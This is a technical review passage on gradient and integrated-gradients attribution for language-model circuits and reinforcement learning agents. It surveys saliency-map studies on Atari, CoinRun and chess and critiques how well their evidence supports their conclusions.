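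Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation in a language model with the activation the same component has on another prompt. The replacement is therefore a value the component actually produces, whereas replacing pixels in a photograph gives the network an unfamiliar picture. Combining the new activation with the rest of the original run may still be unusual, but a researcher can make the replacement and compare the score with the effect it is meant to predict.

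Researchers need to check only a selection of components. *AtP* suggests using gradients to find the components with large effects, then patching random subsets of the rest. If patching these subsets has little effect, researchers can put a statistical limit on the size of any effects the gradients missed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) scores every attention head with attribution patching, then uses a reliability score to flag doubtful estimates and computes a second-order correction only for the flagged heads.

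However, computing each component's effect exactly does not always produce the best circuit. In tests by Arora and colleagues, activation patching, which does compute each effect exactly, had a lower average CPR than ten-step IG. When Mueller and colleagues scored edges on Qwen, activation patching also did worse than EAP-IG, with a CPR for names of 1.21 compared with 1.63. On GPT-2 Small it did better, with 2.30 compared with 1.85. They used fewer examples for activation patching because it is slow, which may explain part of its lower score on Qwen.

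Another reason is that activation patching replaces one part at a time, whereas the benchmark replaces many at once. Suppose two heads do the same job and either is enough, so that m = min(1, a₁ + a₂). Both activations are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Replacing either head alone has no effect, so activation patching gives both a score of 0. Attribution patching also gives both 0, which is exactly the effect of replacing one head. But replacing both lowers m from 1 to 0. If we blend both activations together, IG gives each head 0.5, which correctly indicates that the pair matters.

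IG scores can therefore differ from the effect of replacing a single component and still be more useful for finding a circuit. Researchers should check the scores by replacing groups of components as well as individual ones.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer to choose names using a known circuit, so each method's results can be checked against the correct answer. They measured the chance that an edge in the circuit scores higher than an edge outside it, which is 0.5 for random scores. EAP scored 0.73, EAP-IG scored 0.71 with blended inputs and 0.81 with blended activations, and activation patching scored 0.28. Averaging slopes over blended inputs, which did best on the ordinary models, was no better than using a single slope on this one. The result may not carry over to networks that developed their own circuits in training, because it comes from one artificial model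 with six layers.

Combining methods may be more reliable than choosing one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) summarises a competition based on the benchmark, where combining the results of several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

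## Applying the two methods to reinforcement learning agents

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives a state, such as a game screen or a robot's sensor readings, and chooses an action, which affects the next state it receives. Its policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. Training changes the policy so that the agent earns more total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

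Many agents also have a network that estimates future reward. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define three quantities that such a network can estimate:

- The value V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.
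- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better action a is than the policy's average choice.

The network's estimates are differentiable with respect to the state, so one can compute simple gradients and IG for them just as for a classifier's logits.

### Which number to explain

The user first has to decide which output to differentiate, and this decision can matter more than the choice between the two methods. Suppose an agent can steer left or right. Let h be its remaining health and b the distance of a ball to its left, with Q(left) = 5h + 0.2b and Q(right) = 5h − 0.1b. At h = b = 1, the agent steers left because 5.2 is more than 4.9. With a baseline of zero, the scores are:

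| Output explained | Output at (1, 1) | Score of h | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(left) | 5.2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Q(right) | 4.9 | 5 | −0.1 |
| Q(left) − Q(right) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The simple gradient and IG agree here because the functions are linear and both inputs are 1. Attributing Q(left) makes health look 25 times as important as the ball. But health adds the same amount to both action values, so the agent would steer left at any level of health. Attributing the difference between the two action values gives health a score of 0 and the ball 0.3, which explains the choice.

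Real agents can have an even larger imbalance. In the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best action values, while the average state value was about 15. An attribution of the best action's value would mostly explain why the agent expects a good score, and would explain very little about why it chose that action.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows the same problem in chess. In one position, the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it greatly lowers the value of every move, so a map based on the chosen move's value marks it as important. Puri and colleagues instead apply softmax to the values of all the moves and measure how far the chosen move's share falls when they remove a piece. They also reduce a piece's score if removing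 it changes the relative values of the other moves.

Forty chess players tried 15 puzzles. They solved 57% without a map, 72% with the new maps and only 25% with maps based on the chosen move's value. The paper's text describes the last kind as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its results. These maps come from removing pieces, but a gradient of the chosen move's value would also mix the quality of the position with the reasons for the move.

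The simple gradient and IG are both linear, so one can explain the difference between the outputs for two actions by subtracting the signed scores for one from those for the other. This doesn't work after taking absolute values. With more than two actions, the user has to choose a comparison, such as the second-best action or the average of all actions. The exact advantage is a poor choice for an agent that always takes the best action, because V(s) then equals the best action's value, so the advantage and its gradient are zero wherever that action is the best.

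A policy's logits have the same problem that Srinivas and Fleuret found in classifiers, so it is again safer to explain the difference between two logits than a single logit.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also identify which action each feature favours. They compute a feature's score for every action and assign the feature to the action with the highest score. In the steering example, the ball favours left, while health favours neither. They then combine these assignments to predict the agent's move, giving more weight to features the agent can reach soon. They added this weighting because food and ghosts far from the player in Pac-Man often had very high scores. Such scores may be correct, since an action value includes rewards many steps away, but distant objects may have little to do with the next move.

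A robot's action may be a continuous quantity, such as the force on a joint, instead of a choice from a list. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) considers policies that draw the action from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, and attributes the distribution's mean to the features of the state. The paper uses Shapley values, but the mean is an equally suitable output to explain with gradients or IG. A robot with several joints needs a separate attribution for each joint's action.

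### Frames, memory and baselines

A single game screen does not show which way a ball is moving, so many agents receive several recent frames at once. An attribution then has a separate map for each frame, and the user has to read them together. For example, suppose a controller estimates speed from two readings of a position and outputs 10 × (current − previous). If the readings are 0.5 and 0.4, the output is 1. The IG scores depend on the baseline:

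| Baseline (current, previous) | Score of current reading | Score of previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | −4 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |

The object is at rest in all three baselines, and the two scores always add up to 1, which is the contribution of the motion. But a user who looked only at the current reading's score could conclude that the reading was very important, moderately important or irrelevant, depending on the baseline.

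Other agents have a memory that they update at every step, so an action can depend on much earlier frames. Backpropagation through the memory can compute gradients for those frames too. A map of the latest frame alone leaves out the influence of anything stored in the memory, such as an enemy that has just moved out of view.

IG also needs a suitable baseline for games and robots. A black screen may be a natural baseline for a game with a black background, though black objects would still score zero. Another option is to draw the same scene without a particular object. For a robot, setting every sensor reading to zero may describe an odd or impossible pose, so a real reference state, such as standing still, is easier to interpret. Sensors also use different units, and the choice of units can change a ranking by simple gradients, as it did for temperature, but not a ranking by IG scores.

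Even a correct attribution of one action may miss the cause of a failure. If a robot falls because it took a bad step two seconds earlier, an attribution for the last state before the fall can show why it moved its arms but not why it took that step. The user has to go back through the earlier states to find the decision that led to the failure, then explain that decision.

### Gradient maps of value and advantage

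Wang and colleagues used simple gradients to illustrate a new kind of network. Its early layers process the game screen and then split into two branches, one for the value and one for the advantages. The network combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all actions)

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" computes the gradients of the state's estimated value, and of the best action's estimated advantage, with respect to the input pixels. It shows the absolute values of these gradients in red over the game screen. Its examples come from Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to avoid other cars.

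The value map highlighted the displayed score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map showed little when the road ahead was clear, but highlighted a car directly in front of the player. This makes sense because steering matters most when a collision is close, while distant cars affect the agent's expected reward regardless of its next action.

The maps show clearly why the choice of output matters, but they come from only two moments in one game. They also use absolute values, so they don't show whether a car raised or lowered the output. Because the formula subtracts the average A, adding the same function of the state to every A would change the slopes of the advantage branch without changing any action value. A map of the advantage should therefore use the slopes after this subtraction.

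### Blurring the screen instead

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, judged gradient maps of agents to be generally poor. They argue that a gradient can point towards a change with no physical meaning, such as a pattern of coloured dots that would never appear in the game. They therefore measured what happens when they hide a small part of the screen:

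1. Make a blurred copy of the current frame.
2. Choose a position and replace the area around it with the blurred copy, blending the edges smoothly into the original.
3. Run the agent's network on the altered frame, leaving all earlier frames unchanged.
4. Subtract the new action logits from the original ones, square the differences, add them up and divide by 2. This is the position's score for the policy.
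5. Calculate a score for the value in the same way, from the change in V.
6. Repeat for positions 5 pixels apart across the screen.

Scoring an 80 × 80 screen by blurring one region at a time takes about 256 runs of the network per frame, compared with one backward pass for a simple gradient. The scores are never negative, so they do not show whether an object made an action more or less likely. They can also be positive when the policy does not change. If blurring an object raises each of three logits by 2, its score is 6, although the action probabilities stay the same.

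Greydanus and colleagues describe their method as an approximate slope in the direction of the blur. If the blur changes the frame only slightly, the gradient × input scores, with the partly blurred frame as the baseline, add up to nearly the change in each logit that the blur causes. The method's advantage over a plain gradient map may therefore come partly from measuring the effect of a sensible change to a whole object instead of an arbitrary change to one pixel.

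They applied the method to agents that had learned to play Atari games:

- In Pong, the agent won over 95% of the time, often with a shot the built-in opponent could not return. While it lined up this shot, the policy map highlighted its own paddle and hardly marked the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it had learned a fixed sequence that works because the opponent always responds in the same way.
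- In Space Invaders, the maps highlighted individual aliens before the agent shot them, which suggested that it was aiming. Maps of half-trained agents suggested that they fired without aiming.
- In Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, strong agents dig a tunnel through one side of the wall. The value map began to highlight the tunnel's location within 20 frames and continued to do so for the next 70.
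- In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent played badly and its maps marked corridors but not ghosts. The researchers then noticed that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty, so the reward gave the agent little direct reason to avoid ghosts.

The Ms. Pac-Man finding is useful because it led the researchers to a feature of the reward that they could check. The explanation of the Pong shot is less certain. A weak response to blurring the ball could also mean that the agent remembered the ball's path from earlier frames, or that the blur was too slight to hide its position.

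To test the maps on a known fault, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert and added pixels at the top of the screen that showed which action the expert would take. Other agents saw random pixels in the same place. The two groups behaved indistinguishably, but in all three games tested, the maps showed which agents relied on the hints.

Thirty-one students also watched videos of both kinds of Breakout agent. Without maps, 35.5% chose the agent without useful hints as the more robust one. With maps, 58.1% did, though about a quarter still chose the agent that relied on the hints. The study did not include gradient maps, so it does not show whether they would have helped less.

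The agents had a memory, and Greydanus and colleagues tested its importance by shrinking all the numbers in it by 1%. To a first approximation, this changes each logit by 1% of the sum of the memory's gradient × input scores, with a baseline of zero. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, but Greydanus and colleagues warn that the policy may be sensitive to any change at that moment. The effects of shrinking different numbers in the memory can also cancel out, so a small overall effect does not prove the memory was unimportant.

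### Integrated gradients in a CoinRun agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) uses IG to study an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The game generates a new level each time. The agent has no memory and receives a single frame, but two squares in the frame's top left corner show the character's horizontal and vertical speed. The only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin, so the value is roughly the probability of completing the level.

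They did not attribute the value to pixels. They chose a hidden layer, the third of five convolutional layers, because it seemed to detect objects. If A(x) is the list of that layer's activations for a frame x, and F is the rest of the network up to the value, then V(x) = F(A(x)). Their attribution is

A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

This is IG with a baseline of zero for every activation, and the scores add up to V(x) − F(0). Hilton and colleagues used 10 steps. F(0) was about the same size as the agent's average value, so positive scores represent good news, such as a nearby coin, and negative scores represent bad news, such as an enemy.

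The layer has 32 channels, each of which responds to some pattern wherever it appears on the screen. To make the scores easier to read, Hilton and colleagues used a standard technique to group channels whose scores tend to rise and fall together. They then looked at the parts of game screens that activated each group most strongly. Some groups clearly corresponded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left, so they could colour the map by type of object.

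The agent failed about one level in 200. Hilton and colleagues went through some failures frame by frame and could usually explain them. In one, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it kept moving right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for it to avoid a collision. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. Hilton and colleagues chose these examples by hand, and some failures were partly due to chance, because the agent picks its actions at random according to its policy.

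The attributions also explained sudden errors in the value. In one frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw. Each error lasted one frame and did not affect the agent's behaviour. Attributing the value was the right way to find these errors because they were errors in predicting success.

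Some scores had the wrong sign. The buzzsaw feature, for example, had a positive score at one position and a negative score next to it. Hilton and colleagues suggest that this happens when features usually occur together. If the value should rise by 2% at the end of a level, where there is always a coin and a long wall, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both versions make nearly the same predictions in normal levels. The negative score for the wall would correctly describe the second network, but it would not mean that walls are bad for the agent.

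The method also worked much better on agents trained on many levels. For agents trained on 100 levels, two researchers judged 4% to 53% of the features interpretable, compared with 70% to 96% for agents trained on 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels had largely memorised them and completed fewer than two thirds of new levels. The judgements were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen.

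### Testing the explanation by editing the network

If a feature really detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws but leave its other abilities intact. Hilton and colleagues tested this by changing the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the feature. They did the same for the feature that seemed to detect enemies moving left, and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels:

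| Agent | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common but did not increase other failures. Removing the other feature mainly increased collisions with enemies moving left. Collisions with enemies moving right also increased, possibly because enemies can change direction.

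The last row shows that the explanation was incomplete. An agent completely blind to buzzsaws should fail about as often as the original agent did when they were invisible. The edited agent failed far less often, so the network must have other ways to detect them. Repeating the edit removed at most about half of the agent's ability to see buzzsaws before its other abilities suffered.

This is stronger evidence than a convincing heat map, because the researchers predicted a particular change in behaviour and then produced it. It supports their account of what the features do but does not test the exact IG scores, since another attribution method might have led them to the same features.

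### Following an agent through training

Individual frames can also mislead about what an agent usually relies on. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the scores within each object and average these sums over 50 inputs. They repeat this on the same inputs throughout training, so any change in the averages must come from changes in the network's weights. Large or bright objects may still get high scores for reasons unrelated to the agent's strategy, but this matters less when comparing two agents on the same inputs.

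Besides Atari games, Beylier and colleagues studied a simulated human body that uses its muscles to perform tasks. The agent received both images and proprioception, the body's sense of its own position and movement. The profiles showed that the agent relied too heavily on redundant sensory inputs. The team used LRP for their main results and repeated the key ones with simple gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method. They also tested the agents' behaviour, because a high attribution score alone does not show that the agent needs an input.

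### Rewards without a slope

An action value is only the network's prediction of future reward. We may want to explain the reward itself, for example to find the parts of a language model that help it solve a maths problem correctly. The model writes its solution one token at a time, and a separate program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Backpropagation can't pass through the random choice of tokens or the checking program.

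*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG). The reward has no slope, but the expected reward does, because a small change in an activation changes the probability of each solution. If p is the probability of a solution, the slope of p is p times the slope of log p. The slope of the expected reward is therefore the average, over solutions sampled from the model, of the reward times the slope of the solution's log-probability. Training normally uses this calculation, called a policy gradient, to update the model's weights. IPG keeps the weights fixed and takes the slopes with respect to the model's activations.

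A solution's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the final reward affects the attribution at every step of the reasoning. IPG then averages the slopes along a line from a baseline to the actual activations. The score of component i is

IPGᵢ = Σₜ (hₜ,ᵢ − h′ₜ,ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ E[Aₜ × ∂ log π(aₜ | sₜ; h′ₜ + α(hₜ − h′ₜ))/∂hₜ,ᵢ] dα

Here aₜ is the token written at step t, sₜ is the text before it, hₜ is the list of activations, and π is the probability of the token. Li and colleagues set the baseline h′ₜ to zero and use 10 steps. The advantage Aₜ is a solution's reward minus the mean reward of a small group of solutions to the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of five solutions are correct, each correct one gets 1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. If all five get the same reward, there is no difference in reward to explain.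 Li and colleagues also use a second model to grade solutions, which can give finer distinctions than right or wrong.

The paper derives a form of completeness, in which the scores add up to the difference in expected reward between the actual activations and the baseline. But the derivation requires sampling solutions separately at every point on the line, and the paper describes the method as avoiding these extra runs. Suppose an answer is a single token that is correct with probability 0.8 at the actual activations and 0.5 at the baseline. The scores should add up to 0.3. If all the solutions come from the original model and we subtract only the mean reward, they add up to about 0.22. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this to 0.55. The scores can still rank components usefully, but they are not exact shares of the reward.

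To check the ranking, Li and colleagues set the highest-scoring features to zero. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 63.0% to 28.8%, but only to 59.8% when they removed random features instead. On a test of general instructions, the score fell from 12.1 to 10.8, less than when they removed random features. The highest-scoring features therefore mattered much more for maths than for the general test.

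They also tried to improve two models by amplifying the neurons with the highest scores. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Test | Qwen 1.5B, original | Random neurons | IPG neurons | Llama 8B, original | Random neurons | IPG neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 82.4 | 82.9 | 84.6 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 65.8 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 42.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 10.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
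| GPQA (science) | 24.8 | 26.8 | 33.3 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 27.3 |

IPG improved every result, but most gains were small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, IPG and random neurons differed by one problem for Qwen. On GPQA, random neurons did slightly better than IPG for Llama. Each baseline's result is the best of several settings, which may be why amplifying random neurons often seemed to help.

Li and colleagues compared IPG more directly with ordinary IG, using Qwen and a model that writes longer solutions. They switched off random groups of neurons while each model solved problems, to find the neurons whose loss did the most harm. Of the top 5% of neurons by this measure, 31% were also in IPG's top 5% for Qwen, and 25% for the other model. The figures for IG were 9% and 7%, and a random choice gave 6% for both models. Using the final reward was therefore a better way to identify the neurons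 the models needed, although most of the neurons IPG selected still differed from those found by switching neurons off.

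## Tests of heat maps for reinforcement learning agents

Hilton and colleagues checked their account of the CoinRun agent by editing its network, but few researchers test what they conclude from an agent's heat map. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on heat maps, in 11 of the papers. All 46 assumed that the agent was focusing on the highlighted areas, and 40 also tried to explain its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further evidence.

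| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring or otherwise altering parts of the screen | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Masking whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention weights inside the network | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Some of the claims are hard to test. One paper claimed that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that to be false. Another paper's maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, which is easier to test. The researchers placed an extra pellet right next to the route, and the agent left it uneaten and carried on with the moves it had made in training.

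### Turning a claim into an experiment

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in three parts: which objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. The researcher then changes the game in a way that should not affect the claim and recomputes the map. They made these changes in Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. The game itself draws the altered screen, so the agent receives a normal picture without blurred or blacked-out patches.

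Researchers trained agents to play two games and made three types of heat map, using simple gradients, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and masking of whole objects. They measured an object's importance as the average score in a box around it.

The first claim was that the Breakout agent had learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel and aim at it. If so, the highlighted area should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel's importance fell when it moved left and rose when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. They conclude that the agent does not aim at tunnels in general. They do not report the Breakout results separately for each type of map.

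This experiment recorded the map but not where the agent sent the ball. If the agent had only ever dug tunnels in one place, it might have learned about that place alone, and a faithful map would then fade when the tunnel moved. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that a claim based on a map may fail because the map was wrong or because a person misread it.

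### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The heat maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it fixed, and counting it down from 3,000. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. But the score's importance on the map varied in nearly the same way as in the unaltered game.

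Another claim was that the agent notices enemies when they come close. To test it, they compared each enemy's importance with its distance from the player over 1,000 frames, and then moved the enemies nearer or further away. The table gives the correlations for both claims:

| Quantities compared | Simple gradient | Blurring | Masking objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the score's importance and change in reward | 0.26 to 0.29 | −0.10 to −0.02 | 0.04 to 0.27 |
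| Enemy's importance and distance, normal play | −0.15 to −0.06 | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.28 to 0.12 |
| Enemy's importance and distance, enemies moved | 0 | −0.13 to 0.13 | −0.06 to 0.04 |

(The first gradient entry covers three of the four alterations. The range for masking in normal play leaves out a printed value of −0.298, evidently a slip for −0.030, since its p-value is 0.35.)

In normal play, the blurring maps gave nearer enemies slightly more importance, but this pattern did not hold when the researchers moved the enemies. For the simple gradient, the paper reports correlations of 0 with p-values of 0. That combination makes no sense, so there may be a fault in the calculation.

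The result for the displayed score is weaker evidence against the maps than it first appears, because they marked the score and changing it did change how the agent played. The maps did not show how much the play would change, but a correct map need not show that. Suppose an agent turns left when 2s − 1 is positive and right when it is negative, where s is the score on a scale from 0 to 1. The slope is 2 at both s = 0.9 and s = 0.1, so the simple gradient gives the score the same importance in both cases, although the agent turns left in the first and right in the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1.8 and 0.2. Atrey and colleagues did not include integrated gradients, so nobody knows whether its maps would have followed the agent's behaviour more closely.

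Their correlations should also be read with caution. When an agent died early, they carried its last reward forward and set the score's importance to zero. The reward and the score's importance then both fall below their values in the unaltered game, which could by itself produce a positive correlation. They also write that only one of the four correlations for masking is significant, but their table lists p-values below 0.001 for three of them.

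Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are useful for forming hypotheses about agents but cannot establish explanations. Their evidence covers three claims, two games and one training algorithm. It supports the conclusion mainly by showing how natural interpretations of a heat map can fail.

### An agent that seemed to have memorised its moves

In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) are more optimistic. They studied agents that play Breakout and Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots fish, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. They compared the simple gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and three combinations of the last two. They considered the simple gradient maps very poorly suited to debugging because the maps were so noisy. They preferred guided backpropagation and did not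 test IG.

One Seaquest agent stayed at a fixed depth and shot at whatever appeared to its left or right. Its guided backpropagation map marked a fish at that depth but hardly marked the fish above and below. Rosynski and colleagues conclude that the agent had memorised its behaviour and would perform poorly if, for example, the fish began to swim diagonally.

That may be true, but the only evidence is the map and the agent's ordinary play. They did not test it by changing the game, as the researchers with the extra pellet did. For example, they could have made the fish swim diagonally. A less damaging explanation is that even a capable agent might ignore fish at other depths, because they are no immediate threat to a submarine that stays where it is.

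The choice of guided backpropagation adds to the doubt, because its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of image classifiers. Rosynski and colleagues argue that this criticism does not apply to agents, partly because their maps looked different for well-trained and badly trained agents. Scrambling the agents' weights would have tested this more directly.

The gradients were more convincing as a way to find programming errors. One agent with separate branches for value and advantage scored over 3,000 points, so nothing seemed wrong from its rewards. But the gradients for the value branch were strong and chaotic, which led the researchers to find a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the branches merged. In another agent, the gradients from the output back to the input were all zero. The early layers were learning but the later ones were not, and replacing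 the later ones fixed the problem immediately. A programmer can check findings like these by correcting the code and training again.

Rosynski and colleagues also say that maps can show whether an agent is learning long before its rewards do. One of their new methods gave readable maps after 325 episodes, but rewards took about 1,500 to show progress. Without a comparison to an untrained network, this is weak evidence of learning, because even random weights can produce maps that highlight the edges of objects.

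### Five perturbation methods on four games

Huber and colleagues ran more systematic tests, though only on perturbation methods, which alter the screen and record the effect. They trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods on 1,000 frames from each game.

When Huber and colleagues randomized the agents' weights, most of the maps changed considerably. But the maps from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when only the output layer was randomized, because the method's formula adds up the changes in the outputs for all the actions. When they counted only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

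For faithfulness, they hid the whole screen and then revealed 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map scored highest. If the map is good, the agent's output should recover quickly. They measured the chosen action's value and its advantage over the average action separately, and hid the pixels with either black or random values. The table gives the area under the recovery curve for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better:

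| Order of revealing pixels | Value, black | Advantage, black | Value, random | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering patches with black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Covering patches with grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| Method of Puri and colleagues, black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| Blurring, original formula | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Random order | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

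With black pixels, covering patches was best for the value, while Puri and colleagues' method for explaining a particular move was best for the advantage. In the Ms. Pac-Man frames that the researchers looked at, the maps from Puri and colleagues' method never marked the displayed score, while those from the other methods often did. This makes sense because the score is a good indicator of how the game is going but doesn't help in choosing a direction.

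With random values, however, both methods did worse than a random order. Covering patches with grey instead of black reversed the pattern. Maps therefore did well when the test hid pixels in a similar way to the method that made them. The results also varied greatly from frame to frame, and Huber and colleagues had chosen each method's settings using the same kind of measurement.

To meet the same standard, maps from simple gradients and IG would have to change when the output layer is random, and rank pixels better than a random order under more than one way of hiding pixels, for the value and the advantage separately. IG could easily have the same problem as the patches, since a black baseline may improve its score in a test that hides pixels with black.

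### What people can tell from an agent's map

In the study by Greydanus and colleagues, maps helped students recognise which of two Breakout agents relied on planted hints. The students also had to name the information each agent mainly used. For the agent that relied on hints, 67.7% named the ball when shown no maps, and the same percentage correctly named the hint pixels when shown maps.

Every student watched the plain videos first and then the same videos with maps. Some of the improvement could come from watching twice, though a second viewing alone is unlikely to have led so many of them to the hint pixels. The fault was also easy to show on a heat map, because it was a row of pixels in a fixed place. For the agent without useful hints, the maps marked several objects, and the share of students who named the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%.

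In 2021, Tobias Huber and other researchers combined heat maps with strategy summaries, selected moments that give an overview of how an agent plays. Huber and colleagues cite that user study as a sign that simply displaying heat maps may not be a suitable final explanation for users. Neither study used simple gradients or IG.

### Simple gradients and IG on the same agents

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of simple gradients and IG on the same game-playing agents under interventions. A master's thesis by Helmboldt (2022), *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set up deletion tests of simple gradients, SmoothGrad and several other methods on a Breakout agent, but discusses IG only as related work. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applied IG to agents that control robots. It compared the IG maps with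 maps made by Grad-CAM and by covering parts of the image, described those made by covering as the most "interpretable", and used only those for the rest of its analysis. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a benchmark for explaining agents in the open-world game Crafter, uses SHAP but not simple gradients or IG.

The closest comparison is in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026), which applied simple gradients, IG and DeepLIFT to six policies that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, one stop at a time. The deletion test altered the customers with the highest scores and recorded whether the policy chose a different next stop. The three methods scored nearly the same on this test but gave different explanations. For the policies with a standard attention design, the simple gradient gave about 60% of the importance to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while IG gave the largest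 share, over 40%, to delivery time windows. For the policies with a graph-based design, the simple gradient and IG both gave the most importance to geometry.

Some of this disagreement is expected, because the two methods measure different things. But a dispatcher who wants to know which constraint drove a decision would still get a different answer from each method, and a near-tie in the deletion test gives no reason to prefer either.

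### An experiment that could decide

A better test would combine parts of the existing studies:

1. Train several agents in a game whose state a researcher can edit. Give some of them a known fault, such as reliance on hint pixels.
2. Compute simple gradients, gradient × input and IG for the same output, such as the logit of the chosen action minus that of the runner-up. Use at least two IG baselines, including the same screen without the object of interest. Add a perturbation method, an edge detector and a random ranking for comparison.
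3. Add up the scores within each object and write down, before any intervention, which objects should matter most.
4. Remove or move one object at a time in the game itself and record whether the agent's next action changes.
5. Let the agent play on from the altered state and record the reward.

The last step matters because an input can affect the next action without affecting the outcome. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) tested robot policies that take in camera images and written instructions, hiding the highest-ranked inputs and rerunning each policy from the same starting point. On a measure of how much success was lost, rankings based on the task's outcome scored 0.81, rankings based on the immediate change in action scored 0.67, and a random order scored 0.28.

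To be fair to both methods, the experiment should include small movements as well as complete removals. But even a small movement changes some pixels a lot. When a white ball on a black screen moves one pixel to the right, some pixels change from black to white and others from white to black. The simple gradient may therefore predict the effect badly, even though it is meant to describe small changes. IG would predict the total effect exactly if the altered screen were its baseline, because of completeness, so a fair test has to fix the baselines before choosing the interventions.

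*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes an emulator that could serve as another testbed. It reproduces the Atari console exactly on 64 games and also supplies gradients, though these come from a smoothed version of the console's logic. Because the console's workings are known, researchers could test whether an attribution method finds the actual cause of a pixel on the screen. The emulator would not make an agent's network easier to check, however, so testing an explanation of the agent's move would still require interventions on the agent or its game.
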